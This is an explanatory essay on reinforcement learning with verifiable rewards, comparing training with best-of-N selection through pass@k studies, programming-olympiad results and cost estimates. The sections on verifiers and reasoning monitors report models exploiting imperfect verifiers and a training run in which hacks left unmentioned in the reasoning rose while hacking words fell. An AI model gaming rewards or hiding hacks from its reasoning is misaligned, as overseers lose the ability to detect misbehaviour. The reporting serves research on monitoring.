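For an answer with success rate p, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting that answer's true chance of being correct. Damani and colleagues found that this training improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, without lowering accuracy. Ordinary training on correctness made calibration worse.

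With an imperfect verifier, the best confidence to state is the chance that the verifier accepts the answer. In the worked example with p = 0.2, that chance is 26%, not 20%. If the model learns to exploit the verifier, it can earn full reward by stating complete confidence in wrong answers.

### When the check becomes the target

Training on a verifier can also make its verdicts less informative. Suppose the verifier in the worked example instead always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Before training, 20% of all answers are correct, compared with 69% of those that pass, so passing is useful evidence. Now suppose training removes every answer the verifier rejects and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. The model is then right 69% of the time, the same as with unlimited selection. But every answer now passes, so the verdict no longer separates right answers from wrong ones,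 and best-of-N with this verifier adds nothing. If some of the accepted wrong answers are easier to produce than correct ones, further training can lower the success rate while the pass rate stays at 100%.

A developer can avoid this by keeping some checks out of the reward, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel and HealthBench. Using such a check to decide when to stop training also optimises the model slightly for that check, but choosing among a few saved versions is much weaker optimisation than thousands of training updates.

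The same problem affects checks on how a model reached its answer. Developers read a model's written reasoning to find reward hacking, but training can put pressure on that reasoning too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), uses a small training run that was not part of any production model to estimate the effect of this pressure.

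During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. After Google removed the reward's access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed about constant in a comparable run, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning had caused the decline in such talk.

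If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who tracked hacking by the words in the reasoning would have seen a decline while the model was hacking more.

Reasoning that didn't mention a shortcut also became weaker evidence of an honest solution. Suppose one answer in ten is a hack throughout the run, and a monitor catches every hack that the reasoning mentions. Hacks would then make up 1.2% of the answers that pass the monitor at the start of the run and 3.9% at the end.

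## Whether training lets a model solve problems it could not solve before

Training on a correctness reward makes a model solve more problems on the first attempt. The model may simply find its existing solutions more often, or it may learn to solve problems that used to defeat it. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that training only makes existing solutions more frequent. Their argument runs as follows:

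1. Pass@k at large k shows which problems a model can solve, since one success in many attempts is enough.
2. Models trained with RLVR beat their base models at small k, but the base models overtake them at large k.
3. This training therefore concentrates ability that the base model already has, and adds none.

Pass@k is an average, however, and it can fall while some problems become solvable. If both models make n attempts at every problem, the change in pass@n is

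(problems newly solved − problems lost) / all problems

If training makes 10 problems solvable and 30 others unsolvable for a model, coverage falls even though the model can solve 10 new problems. Researchers therefore need separate evidence for the claims that training produces no new solutions, that average coverage falls, and that the model loses the ability to solve particular problems.

### The evidence of Yue and colleagues

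Yue and colleagues compared base models with trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Other researchers had trained these models with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. Each model wrote between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem. The prompt was the same before and after training and included no worked examples.

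The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, two other trained models led by nearly 30 points at first, but their base models eventually overtook them.

The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, another trained model failed to solve four problems that its starting model had solved, but it solved one that the starting model had not.

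Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves. The table shows how longer GRPO training affected its performance on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
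| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps of GRPO training, coverage on MATH-500 was slightly higher than before training, as it was with all five other algorithms tested. Further GRPO training lowered coverage on both sets while pass@1 rose slowly. So even within this study, whether the base model has higher coverage than the trained one depends on the benchmark and how long training runs.

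To test whether the trained model's reasoning was new, they measured the perplexity of its answers under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is lower when the base model assigns the text a higher probability. They used 16 answers from each model to two AIME problems. The trained model's answers had about the same perplexity as the lower-perplexity answers from the base model itself.

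This is weak evidence that the base model would have found the same solutions, because it covers only two problems and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step. Suppose the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of one in a million. That token adds 13.8 to the total negative log-probability but only 0.0138 to the average, which raises the perplexity by 1.4%. The perplexity would therefore look normal even though the base model would almost never write that solution.

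DeepSeek used distillation to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning written by the much stronger R1. The distilled model's coverage was well above its base model's at every k that Yue and colleagues tested. Training can therefore raise coverage at large k, at least when the training data contain solutions from a better model.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A high pass@1,024 on AIME could therefore be partly due to luck, and base models might benefit most from it because their answers vary more.

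In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted an answer as correct only if its reasoning was also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems, and used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge the arguments. The base model again caught up when only final answers counted, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024 when the reasoning also had to be right.

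The judge's errors matter with this many attempts. If a base model reaches the right number by luck 20 times and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad arguments, there is a 64% chance that it accepts at least one. Such errors would raise the base model's score, so they cannot explain its deficit. Wrongly rejecting valid but untidy reasoning could explain some of it. Wen and colleagues therefore had each answer judged several times, compared strict and lenient ways of combining the verdicts, and read doubtful cases themselves.

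Even by the stricter count, the two models had close scores on MATH-500 and on a set of easier competition problems, and training brought no gain on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics questions and free-form answers were too unlike the training problems, which all had whole-number answers.

Yue and colleagues had also checked whether the models reached correct answers by luck. They took the GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts and read every solution with the right final answer. The base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems whose answers the base model could sometimes guess without reasoning. Of the seven remaining problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, five had a valid solution, one did not, and one was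 unclear. The trained model had valid solutions to four of six such problems.

Most of the rare successes examined in these checks were real rather than guesses, but the checks covered few problems and used models smaller than the 32-billion-parameter pair. Guessing may explain more of the successes for some pairs of models than for others. A high pass@k score in mathematics is therefore good evidence of ability only if someone has checked the reasoning.

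Programming largely avoids this difficulty, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. The results still differ between models. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with the trained models in programming too, but Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of the distilled model it was trained from on most versions of LiveCodeBench, up to 1,024 attempts.

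### How often the base model really overtakes

Two curves drawn from a sample of problems can cross by chance, so Yang developed a test for crossovers. Separate error bars at each k cannot establish a crossover, because it requires the trained model to be ahead at some k and behind at a larger one, and the estimates at neighbouring k reuse the same answers. Yang gives each problem a random weight, the same at every k, and recomputes the whole difference between the curves thousands of times. Yang then draws a band that should contain the entire true difference with 95% confidence. The data support a crossover if the band lies above zero at one k and below zero at a larger one.

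Yang applied the test to nine public models, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. The curves of six models crossed the base model's curve, including all four from the study by Yue and colleagues. Only one crossover met the criterion, by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and it no longer did after a correction for testing many models. The other crossovers could still be real. For one of the models, a test on 1,000 problems with 256 answers each would confirm a crossover of the estimated size only 14% of the time. Adding problems helps much more than drawing more answers to the same ones.

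Token limits can hide a crossover. DeepScaleR-1.5B is a small model made by training a distilled model with RLVR. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the trained model stayed ahead of the starting model through k = 64, but the starting model had two and a half times as many answers cut off. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, few answers were cut off, and the test supported a crossover.

A tight limit on answer length can also make training appear to reduce the number of problems a model can solve. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, the trained models had more answers cut off than the base model and fell behind it at every k. There was no such loss with a limit of 8,000 tokens. In another case, the base model failed to finish 78% of its answers, and training raised pass@128 by 38 points, though much of that gain probably came from the model learning to end its answers.

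Yang then ran a cleaner comparison with 1,060 competition problems absent from DeepScaleR's training data, a limit of about 32,000 tokens, and 128 answers per problem. The table shows changes from each starting model in percentage points. The numbers of newly solved problems are calculated from Yang's figures.

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Newly solved | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
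| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 12 | 33 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 11 | 33 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | 22 | 14 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | 21 | 22 |

The test supported a crossover for the two small models but not for the two larger ones. The small models first fell behind their starting models somewhere between about 11 and 63 attempts. All four models solved some problems that their starting models had not, and failed on some that their starting models had solved. Chance accounts for part of these gains and losses, because a model can solve a problem it rarely solves in one sample and fail on it in the next.

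Mingjie Liu and colleagues built ProRL-1.5B to show that earlier experiments had been too short and too narrow. Their 2025 paper, *ProRL*, argues that prolonged training on several kinds of task expands what a model can solve. According to Wen and colleagues, it reports new patterns of reasoning but also losses in pass@k. ProRL-1.5B had the largest first-attempt gain in the table but still fell behind its starting model at large k, so long and varied training did not prevent the crossover on competition mathematics. Yang's comparison does not cover the other kinds of task, where the case for longer training may be stronger.

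### How success rates rise while coverage falls

Before training, ProRL-1.5B's starting model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL-1.5B solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Chance does not explain the difference. When Yang split the trained model's attempts into two halves, it solved the first problem 53 and 52 times out of 64, and never solved the second in either half.

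The average success rate on the two problems (pass@1) rose from 11% to 41%. But the starting model solved both problems within 128 attempts, and the trained model solved only one. If the success rate had risen to 41% on each problem, a few attempts would have been enough to solve either one.

The earlier reweighting formula multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every problem, so it cannot turn equal starting rates into 82% and 0%. Yang found such differences in all 20 comparisons, which included programming problems and models from several families. Yang attributes them to training also sharpening the distribution of answers, which makes the result depend on how concentrated the wrong answers are.

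Suppose a model gives the correct answer 10% of the time on each of two problems. On the first, 90 different wrong answers have a probability of 1% each. On the second, one wrong answer has a probability of 60% and 30 others have 1% each. A simple form of sharpening is to square all the probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1. This raises the probability of the correct answer to 53% on the first problem and lowers it to under 3% on the second.

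The lost problems fit this account. Over 99% of the trained models' answers to them ended normally, with a final answer in the expected format, and a check found no correct answers that the software had missed. A single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of the answers, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the models could still solve. In half the cases, it was the base model's most common mistake. On one olympiad problem whose answer is 179/250, ProRL-1.5B gave 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts. In some of those attempts, it identified the overlapping region that the correct solution has to account for, but then gave reasons not to use it.

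Yang also gave ProRL-1.5B the beginning of a correct solution to each of nine lost problems. The model never reached the answer when given up to 128 correct tokens. When given 4,096, which was nearly the whole solution in many cases, it succeeded 17% of the time, and five of the nine problems remained unsolved.

Some of the supporting figures are less persuasive than they look. Removing the 33 lost problems necessarily turns each small model's deficit at k = 128 into a lead, because only newly solved problems then contribute to the difference. Of the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once in 128 attempts, DeepScaleR-1.5B never solved 59% and ProRL-1.5B never solved 44%, but an unchanged model with a success rate of 1 in 128 would also fail all 128 attempts 37% of the time. Sampling many more times gives better evidence of real losses. In an earlier test with a shorter token limit,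 ProRL-1.5B still had not solved 13 of 22 lost problems after 4,352 attempts.

### Loss of variety and the runs to 4,096 attempts

Yang also trained one small base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in five separate runs. Four runs used GRPO for 100 updates each, with groups of 4, 8 or 16 answers, and one of these four had a weaker KL penalty. The fifth run used supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions to 1,405 problems.

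The base model gave an average of 18.2 different final answers to each problem, and the most common one made up 51% of the total. The model trained with GRPO gave about 4 different answers, and the most common made up about 84%. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning gave 8.6, and the most common made up 69%.

Less variety does not fully explain the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random, token by token, as the base model's. Its coverage at large k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A higher temperature spreads probability over more tokens, but it does not necessarily restore solutions that training made rare.

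Yang tested the models on 3,000 new problems to see whether they would catch up with enough attempts. Each model wrote 256 answers to every problem, then 4,096 fresh ones to the 700 hardest. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model between 178 and 234 attempts and stayed behind. After 4,096 attempts, they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while the fine-tuned model had solved 24 more. On a single attempt, GRPO gained more than fine-tuning, with 23 points in the run with groups of eight compared with 12.

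The GRPO deficits are small, and at k = 4,096 all four confidence bands include zero. Only the run with groups of eight had a statistically supported crossover. The fine-tuned model had a statistically supported lead throughout, but it had learned from solutions that the GRPO models never saw, much as a distilled model learns from its teacher, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the extra information. All the runs were also short; DeepScaleR and ProRL had 17 to 30 times as many updates.

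### Problems that become solvable during training

To look directly for new successes, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set (*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, June 2026). They tracked 976 problems from other benchmarks, drawing 256 answers to each at several points. The base model had failed every attempt at 265 of the problems.

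After two passes, the model solved 70 of those 265 problems at least once, but by the end of training it solved 38. By then it also no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve, so coverage fell by 11.7 points.

Some of these changes are sampling noise. A second batch of 256 answers from the unchanged base model would have solved a few problems that the first batch missed. If a problem has only one success across both batches, that success is equally likely to fall in either, but if it has five, the chance that all of them fall in the later batch is only 3%. Of the 38 problems gained by the end, 17 had at least two successes and three had at least five. Of the 152 lost, 91 had at least two successes before training and 32 had at least five. Among hundreds of problems, three gains with at least five successes could be chance, but 32 such losses are much harder to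 explain by chance.

Some gains may also come from learning the answer format. On OlympiadBench, one of the sets, the base model solved about 71% of the problems in these counts but 78.5% in the study's main results, which accept a correct answer in any box in the response. The base model may therefore have solved some problems counted as unsolved but given the answer in the wrong format. A model that learned the format would then appear to have learned to solve them.

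Sun and colleagues' programming puzzles about coloured tape are a clearer case of a new success. Before training, their model failed in all 12,800 attempts, and afterwards it solved nearly every puzzle. The original success rate may not have been exactly zero. But the puzzles are a counterexample to the claim that training produces no new solutions, if that claim means that sampling the base model a realistic number of times would have solved the same problems. The claim is almost empty if it means only that the base model gave every solution some tiny probability. The training relied on partial credit and closely related practice problems, so the result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary run does the same.

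### Learning from groups with no correct answer

Yuan and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining, by which they mean continuing to train on a problem after it can no longer add to coverage. Increasing a problem's success rate p by a small amount raises its pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that amount. For k = 256, this multiplier is 256 at p = 0 but only about 4 × 10^(−13) at p = 1/8. If one in eight answers to a problem is already correct, further training on it can make the model more reliable, but it also makes the model's answers more alike and can hardly raise pass@256.

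In their run, the share of groups with seven or eight correct answers out of eight grew from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on the two larger test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have kept most of the gain in pass@1 and avoided much of the loss in pass@256.

Yuan and colleagues then trained models only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. A model learns nothing from such groups under standard GRPO, so they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and used an advantage calculation that preserves this penalty when the whole group is wrong. The update makes the sampled wrong answers less likely, and because probabilities sum to 1, other answers become more likely.

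Training against wrong answers can help even if no correct answer appears during training. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.001 and one common mistake has a probability of 0.6. If training removed the mistake and kept the relative probabilities of the other answers the same, the correct answer's probability would rise to 0.0025, and pass@256 would rise from 23% to 47%. But the update has no information about which remaining answer is right, so it may just as well make another mistake more likely.

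Training only on these groups raised pass@256 above the base model's on both of the difficult benchmarks reported. This shows that a correctness reward can increase coverage, but not that the base model was unable to solve the problems before. Eight failures are poor evidence of that, because a model with a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts would still fail all of its first eight attempts 87% of the time.

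The final method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, uses the eight results for each problem to estimate how much that problem could still add to coverage. It gives the most weight to problems with no successes, less to those with one to three, and none to those with four or more. The table compares it with GRPO on pass@1 and pass@256.

| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO | Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
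| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 77.5 / 93.0 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 10.8 / 46.7 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

The method avoided the loss of coverage but slightly reduced first-attempt accuracy. Its 10-point gain on AIME is three problems out of 30, and on the two larger difficult benchmarks its pass@256 was within 0.2 points of the base model's. With only one training run per method, the results are better evidence that this method prevents losses than that it adds many new solutions.

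### When gains must come with losses

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a theorem that seems to settle the matter against training. It describes a model as choosing among a fixed set of solution strategies, which it shares across all problems. If the model uses strategy j with probability w_j, and that strategy solves problem x with probability q_xj, the success rate on the problem is

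p_x = the sum over j of w_j × q_xj

Training changes only the probabilities w_j. Liu assumes that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Since the probabilities sum to 1, using one strategy more means using another less, which lowers the success rate on the problems that only the less-used strategy can solve. Every change that raises pass@1 therefore makes some problems less likely to be solved.

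For example, suppose strategy A always solves seven of ten problems and always fails on the other three, while strategy B does the reverse. The base model uses each strategy half the time, and training raises its use of A to 80%.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62% |
| 2 | 75% | 78% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 84% |

The trained model scores higher than the untrained model on the first attempt but falls behind by the third. It can still solve every problem it could solve before training, but it solves three of them less often.

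Liu also shows where the theorem fails. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, switching to it doesn't lower the success rate on any of them. The theorem can also fail when each strategy is the best on some problem. For example, suppose a generalist strategy solves three problems with probabilities of 0.96, 0.96 and 1, while two specialblist strategies solve them with probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, and of 0.9, 1 and 0.5. A model that uses the specialists 60% and 40% of the time has success rates of 0.96, 0.94 and 0.5. Switching entirely to the generalist leaves the first rate unchanged and raises the other two, even though each strategy is the best on one problem.

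Training can lower a success rate only if problems also share strategies. If the model could adjust its choice of strategy separately for each problem, exact training would never lower a success rate. Even when training does lower some success rates, the base model may not overtake the trained model. It is certain to do so only if the hardest problems depend entirely on strategies that work less often than average. If those problems still have a strong backup strategy, the trained model can stay ahead at every k.

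The theorem explains how training on some problems can harm performance on others. It cannot show that training never teaches a new method, because it assumes that training changes neither the set of strategies nor how well each one works. It therefore does not cover a model that learns a new technique or makes fewer arithmetic errors in an old one. Liu trained no language model and compared the theory with one published set of results, so it is still unknown how often real models meet this assumption.

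### Protecting rarely solved problems

Those results come from *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026), which proposes a way to prevent such losses. Zhou argues that the problems most at risk are those the base model solves only occasionally. Most groups of answers to such a problem contain no correct answer, so GRPO seldom reinforces the solution. Meanwhile, updates on easier problems change the same weights, and the model can stop producing the rare solution before training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it.

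Zhou's method, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, draws eight answers to each training problem from the base model. If at least one is correct, the model trains on the problem with ordinary GRPO. If none is, a KL penalty replaces the GRPO update and keeps the model's answers to that problem close to the base model's. The method draws new base-model answers every 100 updates, so that one unlucky group does not determine how a problem is treated for the whole run.

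Zhou reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 than GRPO alone, but these figures need independent replication. The scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match, to the decimal, those that Yue and colleagues had already published on both benchmarks at k = 1 and k = 256. Zhou presents them as new measurements from a run with different settings, but separate runs would be very unlikely to produce identical scores. The same doubt applies to Liu's comparison, which uses Zhou's results.

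Yuan and colleagues train most on problems with no observed success, and the proposal does the opposite. Making wrong answers less likely might uncover a rare solution or might replace one mistake with another, while anchoring can only preserve what the base model already does. The anchor also has to act early, because it compares the current model with the base model on answers that the current model writes. Once a solution has become too rare to appear in those answers, the penalty can do almost nothing to bring it back.

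## Results and costs of training, selection and the two together

Programming contests allow a fairly direct comparison of training and selection, because researchers can run different systems on the same problems and score them with the contest's own tests. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, has six problems, each worth up to 100 points and divided into several subtasks. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask. Failed submissions don't lower the score, so even a system that submits 50 random attempts benefits from some selection by the grader.

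### The 2024 olympiad

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of the o1 reasoning model with extra reinforcement learning on programming. It wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, and software then chose which ones to submit:

1. The model wrote programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input is valid.
2. The software ran every candidate on these inputs and grouped the candidates whose outputs were identical.
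3. It ranked the groups using a trained scorer, with penalties for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public tests.
4. It submitted programs from the highest-ranked groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

OpenAI later tested o3, a model with much more reinforcement learning, on the same problems. A gold medal required about 360 points.

| System | Programs submitted per problem | Score out of 600 |
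|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 at random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 selected | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3 | 50 selected | 396 |

Selection raised o1-ioi's score by 57 points over choosing programs at random, but submitting every program would have raised it by 206, so the procedure missed many good programs. OpenAI needed neither the grouping nor the trained scorer with o3, which had developed its own way of checking answers during training. It often wrote a slow, simple program that tried every possibility, then compared that program's output with the output of the faster program written for submission.

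These scores don't isolate the effect of training. The o3 version was newer, had more recent training data and was given whole problems instead of separate subtasks, and OpenAI did not report how much computation each attempt used. The o3 result still relied on selection, because OpenAI drew 1,024 answers per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. OpenAI gave no score for 50 answers chosen at random.

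OpenAI also estimated ratings on Codeforces, a website that ranks programmers by their contest results. The extra training on programming raised the rating from 1673 for o1 to 1807 for o1-ioi. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and using the full selection procedure raised it to 2214. The rating for o3 was 2724. The simple filter raised the rating more than the modest amount of extra training did, and the much larger step to o3 raised it more than either.

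### Selection and imitation on the 2025 problems

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) tested selection without further training. They generated 5,000 programs per subtask with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and grouped them by output, much as OpenAI had done. They then had the same model compare pairs of programs from different groups, and ranked the groups by number of wins.

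With 50 submissions per problem, this tournament scored 447 points on the 2025 olympiad, just above the gold threshold of 438. Choosing submissions at random scored 300, and choosing the programs with the longest reasoning scored 277. OpenAI used a similar rule to choose o3's submissions, so the rule may have contributed little to o3's result. The tournament's score rose from 332 with 50 programs per subtask to 447 with 5,000, but the gap between its score and the score with unlimited submissions also widened.

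Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*) trained a small NVIDIA model, Nemotron-3-Nano, and reported its score on the same olympiad after each stage. They first fine-tuned it on 1.2 million solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then trained it with GRPO, rewarding fully correct programs.

| Stage | One attempt | Best of 200 attempts |
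|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 130 | 272 |
| After imitation | 280 | not reported |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | 461 |

After imitating the teacher, the model scored slightly higher with one attempt than it had before with 200 attempts and the official tests to choose among them. Selecting among 200 attempts would not have replaced the teacher, which scored about 332 with one attempt.

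Reinforcement learning added only 11 points after the imitation stage, but without that stage it raised the original score by about 19 points in 30 steps. Ficek and colleagues point out that only groups with both correct and incorrect programs provide a signal, and that a single reward has to cover answers of up to 255,000 tokens. The reinforcement learning was also short. The chosen version trained for 39 steps on about 40,000 of its own answers, while the imitation stage went through its 1.2 million examples three times. The experiment shows the value of a strong teacher, but it does not test what reinforcement learning could achieve with a similar budget.

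### Feedback between attempts

Ficek and colleagues then used GenCorrect to improve the small model's answers over five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the software submits ten that differ from one another. The grader returns a score for every subtask. The next round's prompt includes these scores and three of the earlier programs, so the model can keep what worked and work on the remaining subtasks.

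The small model's score rose from 361 after the first round to 468 after the fifth, slightly above the 461 it reached when the grader scored 200 independent attempts. GenCorrect used only 50 submissions per problem, but the model wrote up to 1,000 programs to produce them. The score of a larger model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, rose from 344 to 502.

The feedback comes from hidden tests written by the olympiad's organisers, who know the correct outputs, and each score shows which parts of the problem a program solves. A programmer with a new problem can use the same procedure only if they have similarly informative tests. At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where programs are graded only as fully correct or not, five rounds raised the small model's average from 8.6 to 9.4 problems out of 12. Ficek and colleagues suggest that progress stopped sooner in this contest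 because its feedback is less detailed.

NVIDIA ran an adapted version of the larger system during the 2026 olympiad, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It scored 535.4 points, while the best human contestant scored 498.27 and a gold medal required 361.12. The standard five-round procedure averaged 521.7 points over five later runs. The live system had more computing resources than the contestants, using up to 760 GPUs.

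For the live run, Ficek and colleagues gave up some accuracy on each attempt to make the model faster, by storing its numbers at lower precision and making other changes. The changes lowered its score for one attempt on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points, but the model wrote 3.7 times as much text per second, enough to produce the large batches that GenCorrect needed.

### When training pays for itself

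Suppose a company pays $0.10 for each attempt and submits the best of 16. Each query then costs $1.60. If a $100,000 training run makes a single attempt equally reliable, each query costs $0.10 and the company saves $1.50. Training has paid for itself after about 67,000 queries. In general, if training costs T, selection uses N attempts and each attempt costs c, the number of queries needed is

T / ((N − 1)c)

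This number changes considerably with the details:

| Change to the example | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| None | 67,000 |
| Checking each of the 16 attempts costs another $0.05 | 43,000 |
| The trained model's answers are five times as long | 91,000 |
| Selection stops at the first correct answer, with p = 0.2 | 259,000 |
| The trained model's answers are at least 16 times as long | never |

Stopping early makes such a difference because, with a perfect check and p = 0.2, the model needs an average of only 4.9 attempts out of a maximum of 16. The user may wait longer, since the attempts run one after another instead of all at once.

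The example also assumes that training can match selection. With a perfect check, 16 attempts at p = 0.2 succeed 97% of the time, so the trained model would need to solve 97% of new problems in a single attempt. If training reaches only 60%, the company has to decide how much the remaining failures cost. The company also has to pay for training again if it replaces the base model.

### How much training replaces how much inference

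In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimated the rate at which computation for reinforcement learning can replace computation at inference time. He used two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot accuracy on AIME problems against computation on a logarithmic scale. When computation increased roughly 100 times, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% for inference and from about 33% to 66% for reinforcement learning.

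The gain from training was about half as large for the same multiplication of computation. By extrapolation, going from 20% to 80% through training would take two hundredfold increases, or a factor of 10,000. Ord found similar behaviour in a chart for o3, where about 10,000 times as much training raised accuracy from 26% to 88%. The estimate amounts to

equivalent increase in inference = √(increase in reinforcement learning)

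so ten times as much reinforcement learning is worth about three times as much inference. The inference computation here mostly goes into longer reasoning within one answer, so the rule does not directly compare training with best-of-N.

Increasing reinforcement learning by a factor of 10,000 need not be expensive if the starting amount is tiny. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning initially adds 1% to the cost of pre-training. A tenfold increase raises that to 10%, so the total cost of training rises by about 9%. For a widely used model, this is far cheaper than tripling the cost of every answer. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, however, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concludes that further progress will depend increasingly on inference, which users pay for with every answer.

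Training also tends to make answers longer. Ord estimates that an early reasoning model got most of its improvement from using about 30 times as many tokens. In the cost example, a single answer of that length would be $3.00, nearly twice as much as 16 short ones.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference is often more efficient for problems a model can already solve. But it considers the evidence for the factor of 10,000 weak, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axes, the charts contain few points, and a better training algorithm can change the slope. In one study it cites, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same increase in computation, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

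Epoch also argues that the cost of inference soon falls. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. In February 2026, Epoch estimated that, overall, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. The rate varies by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate by Erol and colleagues that the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024.

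Falling prices also weaken the case for a training run meant to save on inference. Suppose the company in the example handles 50,000 queries a year, and the price of an attempt falls fivefold at the end of each year. Training saves $75,000 in the first year, $15,000 in the second and $3,000 in the third. Total savings would never exceed $93,750, so the $100,000 run would not pay for itself. At constant prices, it would pay for itself in 16 months.

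A developer can also divide a fixed computing budget between training and extra attempts at inference time. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives a rule for this in a simple linear model, in which training also changes how quickly extra attempts reduce the error. The division is best when a little more computation would bring the same improvement spent on either. Applying the rule to a language model would require measuring how much more training and more attempts each improve results on the tasks in question.

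### Drawing several answers from a trained model

Training makes an imperfect check more useful because more of the answers being checked are correct. The verifier in the earlier example accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. With that verifier, raising p from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the highest accuracy selection can reach from 69% to 93%. With up to two attempts, the trained model submits a correct answer 77% of the time, which is more than the untrained model could achieve with any number of attempts.

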